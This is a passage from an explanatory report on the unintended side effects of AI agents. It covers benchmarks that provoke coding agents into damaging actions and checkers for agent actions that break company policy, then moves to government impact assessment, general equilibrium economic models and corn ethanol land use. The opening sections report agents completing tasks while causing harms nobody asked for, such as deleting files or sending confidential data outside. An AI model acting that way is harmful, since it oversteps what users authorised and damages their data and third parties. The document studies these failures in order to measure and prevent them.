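Chen and colleagues selected tasks that provoked harm, so the 37% does not estimate how often coding agents avoid damage in ordinary use. They started from 200 ordinary tasks and had two language models search separately for harmful versions. In each search, the model made a small edit to a request, either leaving out a detail or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a test for one harm that the edit might lead to. An agent then tried the edited task. If it failed, or succeeded without causing the harm, the model revised the edit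 and tried again, up to five times in all. Chen and colleagues kept only the cases in which an agent completed the task and caused the harm, which left 1,046 candidates. Both models then scored every candidate, and the 150 with the highest average scores make up the benchmark.

The search gives a rough idea of how hard the harm was to provoke. The first edit worked in 16% or 21% of searches, depending on which model wrote the edits, and one of the five worked in 64% or 71%. These aren't base rates either, since the model was trying to provoke harm. Still, it seems that a request can lead to damage without sounding at all dangerous. The four agents in the final test were not used in the search and were stronger than those that were, yet they completed the task and caused the harm in 58% of runs.

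The benchmark can overcount or undercount harms. People who reviewed 25 of its tasks accepted 84% as valid, so some recorded harms may be things a user would have allowed or the result of a faulty test. The benchmark can also miss harms, because each task tests for only one and checks only the final state. An agent could delete some other file, or make a private folder public and then private again, without affecting its score.

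### When an action's safety depends on earlier steps

A list of permitted actions is not enough when the same action can be safe in one situation and harmful in another. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in company workflows. For example, sending a draft campaign to an outside platform is routine for a marketing agent, unless an earlier step put confidential prices into the draft. The paper's main test has 100 pairs of workflows. Both workflows in a pair end with the same action, but it breaks company policy in only one of them.

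A checker given only the final action caught 9% of the violations. One that also worked out the state of the workflow, including what the draft contained, who had approved it and where it was going, caught 96%. The 9% was bound to be low, because Cong and colleagues had kept only cases in which no single action revealed the problem. A more informative comparison is with a rule-based safeguard that could read all the earlier steps but did not work out the state from them. It caught only 8%, so having the full history was of little use by itself.

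The designers of a checker for office work can know what to look for, because company policy specifies which approvals and data labels matter. The poverty agent has no equivalent policy. A checker could track the effects of the irrigation pumps only if somebody had thought to include the water level in the next valley and had a way to measure it.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also write down how their models should treat side effects, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a public document on intended behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it added two rules for agents in September 2025. The notes on later revisions, the latest from August 2026, list no change to either rule, though they mention unspecified small edits.

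The first rule, in the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is that an agent may act only within a "scope of autonomy" shared with the user. The scope sets which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop to ask. It can be built into a product or negotiated for a particular job, and it must include a time after which the agent does nothing until the user confirms a new scope. The agent may not go outside the scope even when that seems to be in the user's interest.

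The second rule is that, within that scope, the agent should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and keep each action in proportion to the objective. It should prefer methods that are easy to reverse and disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. For example, if someone asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead.

This second rule is close to an impact penalty expressed in words. It has an advantage over the formulas, because a model that understands why it rescued the vase has no reason to put it back on the conveyor belt. But nobody can calculate what "proportionate" requires, so the model has to judge. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document intends.

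The Model Spec also bars a model from acting directly on OpenAI's broad goal of benefiting humanity without explicit instructions, though the model should consider that goal when it interprets the rules. The reason, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them.

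That restriction would not stop the poverty agent, because its goal comes from the foundation. The scope rule would apply, and the foundation could use it to cap spending or require approval for each new pump. But the foundation and the agent set the scope without the landless families who will pay more for maize, and it can account for the price rise only if the foundation or the agent has predicted it.

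Anthropic says in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), its counterpart to the Model Spec, that it wants Claude to be helpful to the people it works with "as well as to society", while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. This goal is closer to what Korinek and Balwit call social alignment than a rule about staying within a user's scope would be. It leaves open how Claude should weigh a labourer's higher wage against a smallholder's higher costs.

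The constitution shapes Claude's training, but Anthropic warns that the model may not always live up to it. Anthropic's *Alignment* research page lists an October 2026 report with examples of unintended actions the company observed in evaluations and in its own use of Claude.

### Effects outside the test environment

The poverty agent could get a perfect score on a test like SABench even though its payments raise the price of maize. The foundation has authorised the monthly payments, so they are all on the list of permitted changes. If the agent pays the right households the right amounts, it makes no unauthorised changes.

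A longer list would not fix this, because the price rise isn't one of the agent's actions. It comes from thousands of purchases that other people make after the agent has finished. SABench records whether an outsider could see a change, but includes no outsiders who might respond to it. VeriHarm-Bench doesn't simulate anyone who later needs the emptied file. LatentRiskBench considers more context, but only context that already exists when the agent acts.

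All three tests also examine one agent at a time. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked 177,436 publicly available tools that give agents access to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use going to tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65%. Stein estimated use from downloads, 90% of which were for software development, so the figures show that agents are gaining the means to act but give little evidence yet of how they affect an economy.

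Many agents run on the same few models, which makes them likely to act alike. Stein gives the example of financial agents that all withdraw money at once and leave a bank short of cash. Every customer may have authorised their own agent's withdrawal, so checking permissions would not reveal the problem. Stein says such risks are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised. In a trial with the UK's financial authorities, Stein monitored the spread of tools that let agents make payments. Such monitoring can warn regulators early that agents are able to move money on a large scale, but it does not measure how their combined payments affect prices.

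Researchers could test for such effects before they happen in a simulated market populated by AI agents. For the onion glut, they could give 5,000 simulated farmers the same AI adviser, run the market for several seasons, and compare prices and incomes with a baseline run in which the farmers have no adviser.

The simulation could reveal a glut even if each piece of advice was sound and the adviser was permitted to give it. The forecast's accuracy would depend on how closely the simulated farmers behaved like real ones. A language model playing a farmer might switch crops as soon as the price fell, while a real farmer who had borrowed to buy onion seed might have to plant onions again. Researchers would need data on how real farmers respond to prices before they could trust the result.

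## How do governments and development agencies assess effects before they act?

The current tests of AI agents leave out how other people respond to what an agent does. Governments have tried to predict such responses for decades, and their procedures follow similar steps whether the proposal is a railway or a tax. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK finance ministry's guide for officials who propose to spend public money, describes one such procedure in detail.

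### The steps, applied to the poverty agent

An assessment begins with the problem and the desired result. HM Treasury prefers objectives that name an outcome rather than an output, because there is often more than one way to reach an outcome. The foundation should therefore aim to raise the incomes of the region's 10,000 poorest households by a set amount within three years, rather than to install 300 pumps. Its analysts would also write down, step by step, how they expect the money to raise those incomes. One step is that traders bring in more maize when families have more to spend, which is doubtful where roads are bad.

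Analysts next draw up a shortlist of options. HM Treasury recommends about five, always including "business as usual", which serves as the baseline. In that baseline, the province would still run its clinics and some families would still leave for the capital. If analysts make the baseline look worse than it is, every intervention looks better. The other options might be payments alone, payments with grain deliveries, or pumps in half of the villages. HM Treasury also has analysts check whether an option would tempt people to game it, as the clerk might by selling places on the list of eligible households.

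The analysts then decide which effects to study. They might choose maize prices, field wages, groundwater and the province's clinic budget, and leave out competition for jobs in the capital. They can base their predictions on evaluations of earlier programmes, interviews and, for effects that spread from market to market, a model of the whole economy.

Valuing the effects usually means cost-benefit analysis. The analysts put a money value on as many effects as they can, and discount the later ones because people generally prefer to have benefits sooner. The total is the net present value:

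net present value = the sum over years t of (benefits in year t − costs in year t) / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate. Suppose a set of pumps costs $1 million now and raises farm incomes by $250,000 at the end of each of the next five years. At a discount rate of 5%, those gains are worth about $1.08 million today, about $82,000 more than the pumps cost. HM Treasury also asks for switching values, the points at which a change in one assumption makes an option no longer worth the money. The pumps stop being worthwhile if the yearly gain falls below about $231,000, or if lost water costs people in the next valley more than about $19,000 a year. The analysis can identify the second limit only if it counts losses in the next valley.

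A total can also hide who gains and who loses. The higher maize price only moves money from buyers to sellers, so it cancels out in the net present value. The agent's payments would also cancel out if the analysts gave the donors' loss the same weight as the recipients' gain. HM Treasury therefore asks for a separate breakdown of how a proposal affects different groups and places. It also tells officials not to choose by the benefit-cost ratio alone, since some effects have no money value and some estimates are uncertain.

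The foundation would then publish a draft and ask for comments. People in the next valley know which wells already run dry in March, even if few of them could forecast the price of maize. Where the draft predicts harm, the analysts look for mitigation, a change to the plan that reduces the harm. The foundation could pay for grain deliveries in the lean months or limit the hours that the pumps run. The last step is a plan for monitoring. The agent might record maize prices and well levels every month, and be required to switch off the pumps if the wells fall to a level fixed in advance.

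### Four kinds of assessment

Cost-benefit analysis is a method of adding up effects that analysts can apply to almost any decision. Regulatory impact assessment, environmental impact assessment, and poverty and social impact analysis are procedures for particular kinds of decision, and they may include a cost-benefit analysis.

A regulatory impact assessment accompanies a proposed law or regulation. In the UK, it explains why the government wants to intervene, which alternatives officials considered (including non-regulatory ones), and the main costs and benefits.

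Environmental impact assessments are used for projects, such as dams and roads, that could damage their surroundings. The best-known version comes from the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement for major projects that they build, fund or approve. The statement covers significant environmental effects and feasible alternatives, but the agency may go ahead with a damaging project as long as it has studied the damage and explained its decision. In terms of an impact penalty, the agency must estimate the deviation but can choose its own weight λ, which could be close to zero.

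Poverty and social impact analysis looks at who gains and who loses from a policy reform, such as the end of a fuel subsidy. The World Bank introduced it in its 2002 financial year. It focuses particularly on poor and vulnerable people, according to the Bank's 2004 good-practice note. Researchers can combine statistics with interviews, and the Government Outcomes Lab, a research centre at Oxford, notes that they can do the analysis before, during or after a reform. By the 2007 financial year the Bank had carried out 156 of these analyses in 75 countries, according to the brief *How Effective Have Poverty and Social Impact Analyses Been?*.

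Each type of assessment would reveal different problems with the poverty agent's plan. An environmental assessment should detect the falling water table but could easily miss the price of maize. Poverty and social impact analysis is the most likely to identify the landless family, because it starts with groups of people.

### Where to stop tracing effects

Higher maize prices raise farm wages, higher wages may draw children out of school, and less schooling changes what those children earn twenty years later. Each further effect is more expensive to study and harder to predict. Assessors have no formula for deciding where to stop tracing these effects, and their rules of thumb can conflict.

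Some rules use national borders to decide which effects count. HM Treasury counts effects on people who live in the UK and, for foreign aid, on the countries that receive it. Officials assessing a local project must consider whether it affects other parts of the UK. If the poverty agent followed a rule like this and the aquifer ran under a national border, its assessment would leave out the effects on wells on the other side.

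American law relies more on whether an effect is "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase Congress added to NEPA in 2023. Courts have commonly taken it to mean that the effect is likely enough for a person of ordinary prudence to take it into account. The rise in the maize price would meet that test. It is harder to say whether a neighbouring province will copy the scheme. The test sets a loose limit, because many remote effects are easy to foresee in outline. It also doesn't depend on whether the agency could do anything about them. In their question to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Seven County Coalition v. Eagle County Colorado* (2024), the backers of a Utah railway counted five federal appeals courts that let agencies limit a review to effects within their authority, and two that required a review of any reasonably foreseeable impact.

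An effect can also be too small to matter alone but serious in combination with others. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) defines cumulative effects as those an action has when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions. If the agent's pumps lower the water table by 10 centimetres a year and the wells in the next valley have two metres to spare, the wells will last 20 years. With four more schemes like it on the same aquifer, they will last only four, although an assessment of each scheme alone could correctly give 20. A developer can exploit this by splitting a large project into small ones. US lawyers call this segmentation, and courts have treated it as unlawful. An agent that asks for approval one pump at a time could cause the same problem without meaning to evade assessment.

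### Seven County and the railway from the Uinta Basin

In 2020 a group of seven Utah counties applied to build an 88-mile railway from the Uinta Basin, a remote area rich in waxy crude oil, to the national rail network. Producers there had been trucking their oil out over mountain roads. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and studied the line's effects on wetlands, wildlife and air. It noted but did not fully analyse the extra drilling that the railway would encourage and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

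The Board estimated that the additional oil could cause greenhouse-gas emissions equal to 0.04% to 0.1% of the world's total. The upper figure is about what Sweden emits. The Board approved the railway in December 2021. Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups sued, and in 2023 a federal appeals court cancelled the approval. The court reasoned that the railway's purpose was to increase oil production, so the effects of that production were foreseeable, and the Board could have refused permission because of them.

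In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), all eight participating U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to reverse that decision. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that NEPA concerns the project under review. If that project leads somebody else to build or expand a separate one, the separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation", and the agency need not study its effects even when they are foreseeable. This is especially so when the agency has no authority over the separate project, and the Board does not regulate wells or refineries. The reviewed project's own effects can still count when they appear far away or much later, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downriver. Between these cases, agencies may draw any reasonable "manageable line", and judges should defer to it.

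Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on narrower grounds. They asked whether the agency could lawfully have acted to avoid the harm. In their view, the Board could not reject a railway because of what third parties would do with its cargo, so the Board was not responsible for the drilling or the refining.

NEPA does not bind a private foundation abroad, but the two lines of reasoning give different answers when applied to the poverty agent. Under the majority's approach, the falling water table resembles the run-off, since it is an effect of the pumps themselves. A neighbouring province's copy of the scheme would be a separate project that the agent could ignore. The maize price fits neither category, because it results from thousands of small purchases rather than any one project. Sotomayor's question is easier to apply to the price. The foundation is free to cut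 the payments if maize becomes too expensive, so it is responsible for the price unless the connection is very remote.

The majority was reassured that other agencies have authority over wells and refineries. Kranz and Perls object that the Court gave no evidence that those agencies would study the effects. They add that most federal environmental laws deal with one source and one pollutant at a time. A narrow review avoids duplication if another body examines the next project, but otherwise that project's effects go unstudied. This is more likely to happen in a poor region with a weak provincial government.

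### The rules in late 2026

The ruling lets US agencies study more than the minimum, but the federal government has been narrowing what they consider. The White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide NEPA rules in February 2025, leaving agencies with their own procedures. According to Kranz and Perls, those rules had covered cumulative effects for most of the period since 1978, and the council now advises agencies to avoid the concept. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours strong regulation, examined new procedures at three departments. Under all three, agencies should generally not consider effects that are remote in time or place or that result from a long causal chain. This would exclude most systemic side effects. In June 2025 the Interior Department relied on the ruling when it approved the expansion of a coal mine in Montana,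 stating that it did not have to analyse the effects of customers burning the coal.

Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, requires US agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of significant regulations. In 2025 the government extended this review to agencies that had been exempt from it, as *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), explains. The technical instructions for the analysis are in OMB's Circular A-4. Cordes (2026) recounts in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that OMB rescinded its 2023 revision of the circular in January 2025, and the Center for Progressive Reform reports that the 2003 version returned. Another order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), requires agencies to estimate the total costs or savings of each regulation they add or repeal. It is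 part of a campaign to remove ten rules for every new one. Reporting only the savings from a repeal can make it look good while leaving out the benefits that people lose.

UK government departments must follow the *Green Book* when they propose significant public spending, and they also use it for regulatory impact assessments. The February 2026 edition is more than 40% shorter than the previous one, after a review found the old text too long and complex. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* describes plans for business cases that assess together all the projects a place needs. These are meant to credit benefits that the projects produce jointly, but they could also reveal joint harm, such as when five pumping schemes draw on one aquifer.

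The European Commission changed its approach on 28 April 2026. In its new policy paper, it says that new initiatives should come with high-quality impact assessments, and it plans to write the changes into its guidelines gradually. Lawyers at ClientEarth welcomed the commitment to assess and consult, but warned that the Commission could skip both by calling a proposal urgent. The Commission has since replied that it will document any exception properly. The Good Lobby, which campaigns on EU lawmaking, responds that documenting an exception afterwards does not prevent the Commission from making it.

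The World Bank's rules depend on what a loan pays for. Borrowers assess the environmental and social risks of investment projects under a framework that took effect in 2018, and people who believe a project has harmed them through a breach of the Bank's rules can complain to its Inspection Panel. Loans that support policy reforms are closer to the poverty agent's task, but the guidance on them is less strict. A World Bank report on this kind of lending says the Bank should seek to understand the effects of far-reaching reforms on the poor. But the 2004 note calls poverty and social impact analysis good practice, not a fiduciary requirement, so a loan could go ahead without a full analysis.

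### Length, delay and lawsuits

Kavanaugh's opinion also attacks how long assessments take. He writes that judges faulted agencies for leaving things out, so agencies that feared lawsuits wrote ever longer statements, and opponents used the process to delay even wind and solar farms. The result, he says, was fewer projects, higher costs and fewer jobs.

Environmental impact statements are long. Across 568 sets of statements, the Council on Environmental Quality (2019) found that drafts averaged 586 pages, with a median of 403, excluding appendices. In 2023 Congress set a limit of 150 pages, also excluding appendices, and a deadline of two years. Page counts depend on what is included. Kavanaugh put the railway's statement at more than 3,600 pages, while Sotomayor described a 600-page report plus appendices and replies to comments.

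Environmental reviews have become faster. Environmental impact statements finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years from the first formal notice to the final version, 28% less than in 2020, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). Still, C3 News Magazine reports from the council's data that only 39% of the statements completed since the 2023 law met the two-year deadline.

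Defenders of assessment reply that few decisions need a full statement. The White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025) put the share at roughly 1% of NEPA analyses, but that 1% includes the most complex projects. A better argument is that long delays were rare and often came from understaffed agencies and overlapping standards, according to research cited by Kranz and Perls. If so, assessing fewer effects would save less time than the Court hoped.

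Speed may also bring more lawsuits. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, found that agencies that prepared their statements quickly, such as the Forest Service, were more likely to face litigation, and that longer preparation was associated with more victories in court. But the Forest Service also makes decisions about logging on public land, which people might challenge even if the statement were carefully written, so the correlation is weak evidence that haste causes lawsuits. For the Utah railway, the final statement came out 15 months after the counties applied, but almost three and a half years passed between the Board's approval and the Supreme Court's ruling, and construction had not begun. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *NEPA Narrowed* (2025) expects the ruling to shift the risk of litigation more than remove it, and state and local laws to matter more.

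If a 2.2-year review held up the poverty agent's monthly payments, the delay would also do harm, because the 10,000 poorest households would go without about $7.9 million. HM Treasury wants the effort of an appraisal to match a proposal's scale, cost, complexity and risk. By that standard, the foundation could start the payments after a short review, since it can stop them within a month, and finish the groundwater study before it buys any pumps.

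## How do economists predict effects that spread through a whole economy?

The foundation can stop its payments if maize becomes too expensive, but its analysts would rather predict the price before the payments start. They can estimate the price of one good in one place with a short calculation.

### The price of food in one village

Suppose the payments would raise a village's demand for food by 10% if prices stayed the same. How far prices then rise depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers bring more food to market when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut back (economists usually write it as a negative number, but only its size matters here). If the price rises by p per cent, supply grows by p times the supply elasticity, and demand grows by 10 minus p times the demand elasticity. The market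 settles where the two are equal, which gives

price rise = demand shift / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

In a village at the end of a bad road, both elasticities might be 0.5. The price of maize then rises by 10 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 10%, from 40 to 44 cents a kilogram. In a village on a good road, traders send another truck as soon as the price rises slightly, so the supply elasticity might be 9.5. The price then rises by 10 / (9.5 + 0.5) = 1%, to 40.4 cents.

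In the first village, the landless family buys 5% less maize, 47.5 kilograms a month instead of 50, but pays $20.90 instead of $20. Farmers with maize to sell gain from the higher price. In the second village, the landless family pays about 10 cents more and eats almost as much as before, and the local farmers gain very little.

The good road also spreads the loss to people outside the village. Suppose the first village buys $100,000 of food a month, so a 10% price rise adds $10,000 to its food bill. If the village were instead part of a market 100 times its size, the payments would raise total demand by only 0.1%. With both elasticities at 0.5, the price would rise by 0.1%, which adds $10,000 to a food bill of $10 million. Buyers lose the same total, spread over so many people that no survey would detect it.

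The formula is accurate only for small changes, and its elasticities are uncertain. If the supply elasticity in the first village were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the price would rise by 14%. The traders may know whether a second truck is available, but, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, such scattered knowledge is hard for a planner to collect.

### A model of every market at once

The calculation also holds wages and all other prices fixed. To let everything adjust, economists use a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, which is a set of equations describing a whole economy. A computer solves the equations to find the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. UNCTAD's *General equilibrium*, a chapter in the UN trade body's guide to trade policy analysis, recommends such models when a policy is large and the links between markets are likely to matter.

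The modeller begins with a social accounting matrix, a table of who paid whom in one year. The one below describes an invented version of the agent's region, in millions of dollars. Each row lists what a group received and each column lists what it paid, so a group's row and column have the same total.

| Received by | From farms | From other businesses | From households | From outside the region | Total |
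|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms | 0 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Other businesses | 15 | 0 | 40 | 5 | 60 |
| Households | 60 | 35 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Outside the region | 5 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 60 | 100 | 30 | |

Real tables have many more rows. Their data come from national accounts, household surveys, and tax and trade records, and the modeller has to adjust the figures until they balance.

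Economists then write equations in which households choose the goods they like best within their income and firms choose whatever makes the most profit. Most models assume that no buyer or seller is big enough to influence a price. Many also treat all the households in a country as one representative household, which averages the landless family together with the maize trader unless the modeller separates them.

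These equations need elasticities, which the modeller takes from outside the table, often from earlier studies. The modeller then sets the remaining numbers so that the model reproduces the table exactly, a step called calibration. For example, households in the table spend half their income on farm goods, so households in the model do too. Checking that the model reproduces the table can catch mistakes, but a match isn't evidence that the model is right, because the modeller chose the numbers to produce it. UNCTAD says the major criticism of the whole approach is that "the model is never confronted with the data".

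The modeller also has to choose closure rules, which determine which variables the model calculates and which it takes as given. Under one common rule, everyone already has work, so extra demand for labour raises wages. Under another, wages are fixed and some people are unemployed, so extra demand creates jobs.

Finally, the modeller adds the shock, here the agent's payments of $3.6 million a year. The computer then searches for new prices at which supply equals demand in every market, firms make no excess profit, and households spend what they receive. The predicted effect is the difference between the old equilibrium and the new one.

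The choice of closure rule can affect the result more than anything in the table. Suppose the region has plenty of idle workers and land, so prices don't move. Households spend 90% of the new money inside the region, farms and businesses pay most of it back to households as wages and profits, and households spend it again. If everyone keeps to the proportions in the table until the money has leaked out of the region, household income rises by $13.6 million a year, almost four times the payments. Suppose instead that everyone has work and all the land is in use. The region cannot produce more, so the extra spending raises prices and draws in imports, and households as a whole gain roughly the $3.6 million the agent paid.

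Models of real countries show the same sensitivity. *Why the Poor Care About Partial Versus General Equilibrium Effects* (Wobst, 2000) simulates a rise in farm productivity in two versions of a model of Tanzania. Total output, earnings and household incomes all rise strongly in the version with fixed prices, but the standard version gives much more varied results. *Sensitivity of computable general equilibrium models to macroeconomic closure rules* (Laborde Debucquet and Traoré, 2017) uses a standard model of Nigeria and Tanzania. According to AGRODEP's *Macroeconomic Closure Rule Toolbox*, which provides the code, the paper simulates a halving of import taxes and a 10% rise in farm productivity, each under about ten closure rules, and the results depend on the rule.

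The data in a CGE model determine how big each sector is, what households buy and who trades with whom at the start. Full employment, competition and the form of the equations are assumptions. Elasticities fall between data and assumptions, since someone may have estimated them, but perhaps for another country or decade.

Even a model with good numbers may not answer the foundation's question. A static CGE model compares the economy before the change with the economy after everyone has adjusted, and skips the months in between, when a family might have to sell its goat. UNCTAD also says that economists commonly judge a trade reform by adding up the gains and losses in money. They count it as desirable if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do.

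### NAFTA predictions and outcomes

Economists could compare CGE predictions with what happened after the United States, Canada and Mexico brought the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) into force in 1994. Kehoe and Kehoe's *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models* summarised predictions from four modelling teams, which expected a welfare gain worth 2 to 5% of GDP for Mexico, about 0.1% for the United States and nothing for Canada.

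In *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (2003, published as a book chapter in 2005), Timothy Kehoe checked the trade predictions of three of the most prominent models. They had drastically underestimated how much trade would grow and had missed much of the difference between sectors.

*The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform* (Kehoe, 2014) extended the comparison to 2009 for one of the three models, Horacio Sobarzo's. The table gives changes in Mexico's imports from the United States and Canada, relative to Mexican GDP, for eight of the 21 industries. These industries include the three that grew most, the two that grew least and the two for which the model predicted the most growth. The last column comes from a simple rule that Kehoe and colleagues devised later.

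| Industry | Actual change, 1989–2009 | Sobarzo model | Later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | +576% | −12% | +341% |
| Chemicals | +219% | −3% | +116% |
| Beverages | +189% | −2% | +143% |
| Non-electrical machinery | +116% | +21% | +77% |
| Iron and steel | +92% | +18% | +116% |
| Leather | +60% | 0% | +246% |
| Wood | +3% | +12% | +66% |
| Petroleum | −71% | −7% | +68% |

The model predicted declines in the three industries that grew most. Across the 21 industries, the correlation between its predictions and the outcomes was −0.12, so it was of no use for identifying which industries would grow. *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, Kehoe's conference account of the same research, put the average correlation for the models of that time at about zero.

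Kehoe traces much of the error to how these models treated trade. They assumed that each country's version of a good is different, so Mexicans buy some American steel and some Canadian steel even at different prices. In these models, a tariff cut increases existing trade by some percentage. If Mexico imports $10 million of a product, a 20% increase adds $2 million, but if it imports none, any percentage increase leaves it at zero, which economists call being "stuck on zero trade". UNCTAD considers such models especially inappropriate for the least developed countries, because they trade so little. For the same reason, a model of the agent's region could easily fail to predict that a trader will start bringing in maize for the first time.

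After NAFTA, a disproportionate share of the growth came from products that the three countries had hardly traded before. In Canada's exports to Mexico in 1989, about six products made up the top tenth of trade by value and more than 1,300 made up the bottom tenth. Kehoe and colleagues' rule predicts more growth for industries in which little-traded products make up a larger share of exports. The correlation between its predictions and the outcomes in the table was 0.47, and it ranged from 0.19 to 0.55 across the six trade relationships within North America. Kehoe calls the rule "atheoretical" because it does not explain why little-traded products grow. He also noticed the pattern after the agreement took effect, so the rule faced an easier test than the models did.

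Outside events explain some prediction errors. Kehoe describes a model of Spain, which joined the European Community in 1986 and replaced many of its sales taxes with a value-added tax. When the model included only these policy changes, the correlation between its predictions for consumer prices that year and the outcomes was −0.08. Adding the year's other shocks, such as a sharp fall in oil prices, raised the correlation to 0.94, but an assessor working beforehand would have had only the predictions without the shocks. The model did well on outcomes that the reform dominated, such as changes in public finances, where the policy changes alone gave a correlation of 0.99.

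Later models may also do better. *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models* (Fox, Shikher and Tsigas, 2015, preliminary draft) tested two newer models using mostly pre-NAFTA data. One was GTAP, a CGE model that governments use widely. In the other, producers within an industry differ in productivity. Across 32 trade flows, the correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.90 for GTAP, with all its trade elasticities set to 8, and 0.95 for the other model. The second model predicted that trade within North America would grow by 25.9% as a share of the three countries' total trade, and it grew by 26.1%.

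These results are impressive, but Fox and colleagues knew the outcome when they ran the models. GTAP greatly underpredicted the growth when all its elasticities were set to 3, and nobody in 1992 could have checked which value was right. The 32 flows also leave out trade between Canada and Mexico, which was only about 1% of the total but where every model made large errors. That trade started from a very low level, and Kehoe expects models to do poorly in such cases. He doubts that the newer kind of model, as it stands, will help more than the models of the 1990s.

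In *Trade and Jobs*, a US think tank paper, Rosnick and Baker (2016) tested an official CGE forecast of the effects of the 2012 trade agreement between the United States and South Korea. For exports, they found no clear relationship between the industries the forecast favoured and those that did well. The results for imports were more mixed, with a positive and statistically significant relationship in one of four regressions. Their baseline is rough because it assumes each industry's earlier trend would have continued through the aftermath of a world recession.

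### Corn ethanol and land cleared elsewhere

In 2007 the US Congress greatly expanded the Renewable Fuel Standard, which requires suppliers to blend biofuels into transport fuel. One of its aims was to reduce greenhouse-gas emissions. Most studies had found that ethanol from corn (maize) was modestly better for the climate than petrol, because growing corn removes carbon dioxide from the air.

In *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008) pointed out that the cropland used for biofuels was already producing food and feed. If its corn is used for fuel instead, food and feed prices rise, and farmers around the world clear forest and grassland to replace the missing grain. Searchinger and colleagues estimated this indirect land-use change with a worldwide model of crop and livestock markets, which covers many linked markets but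 not the whole economy.

In one simulation, the US produces an extra 56 billion litres of ethanol a year, using the corn from 12.8 million hectares. A by-product of ethanol can replace about a third of the animal feed lost to ethanol production, but corn prices still rise by 40%, soybean prices by 20% and wheat prices by 17%. US corn exports are 62% lower than they would otherwise have been. Farmers elsewhere fill most of the gap, often with lower yields, so they need more land for each tonne. In total, farmers bring 10.8 million more hectares into cultivation, including 2.8 million in Brazil, 2.3 million in China and India, and 2.2 million in the United States.

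Clearing an average hectare releases the equivalent of 351 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Spread over 30 years of ethanol production, this adds 104 grams for each megajoule of fuel. Petrol emits 92 grams per megajoule over its life cycle. Corn ethanol emits 74 grams without land clearing and 177 grams with it, nearly twice as much as petrol. For each megajoule of yearly production, clearing the land releases 104 × 30 = 3,120 grams, while replacing petrol with ethanol avoids about 18 or 19 grams a year. It therefore takes 167 years to offset the emissions from clearing.

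Searchinger and colleagues tested how much their assumptions mattered. In a scenario with higher crop yields, half the emissions per hectare and cleaner ethanol plants, the time ethanol would take to offset the emissions from converting land fell to 34 years. For Brazilian sugarcane ethanol, it was 4 years if the cane replaced pasture, but could reach 45 if the displaced ranchers cleared rainforest.

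In the model, higher prices also lead people to eat less meat and dairy, and about half of that reduction reflects poorer diets in developing countries. The reduction lowers emissions, so an assessor who looked only at greenhouse gases would count it as a benefit. The paper expresses doubt that this benefit is desirable. It also warns that barring fuel crops from newly cleared land would achieve little, because ethanol producers would buy crops from existing fields and food growers would clear new land.

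Later estimates were mostly much lower. Hertel and colleagues (2010), using a version of GTAP, estimated 27 grams per megajoule. In their model, new fields replaced only 28% of the diverted land, because by-products and market responses such as higher yields reduced the need for them. The share was 84% in the 2008 study, which assumed that good and bad effects on yields would cancel out. Plevin and colleagues (2010) varied the uncertain inputs together and got a 95% range of 21 to 142 grams. Scully and colleagues (2021) reviewed newer studies and settled on 3.9 grams.

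Regulators still had to choose a number. California's fuel standard, which scores each fuel by its emissions, counted 30 grams for corn ethanol's land-use change in 2009 and lowered this to 19.8 in 2015. The table adds each estimate to the 74 grams from the 2008 study so that the totals can be compared with petrol's 92 grams.

| Estimate | Land-use change (g/MJ) | Total for corn ethanol (g/MJ) |
|---|---|---|
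| Searchinger and colleagues, 2008 | 104 | 177 |
| California, 2009 | 30 | 104 |
| Hertel and colleagues, 2010 | 27 | 101 |
| California, 2015 | 19.8 | 94 |
| Scully and colleagues, 2021 | 3.9 | 78 |

On these figures, ethanol is better than petrol only if land-use change adds less than 18 grams, and some estimates are above that and others below. The totals give only a rough comparison, because ethanol plants have become more efficient and each regulator uses its own figures for the rest of the life cycle.

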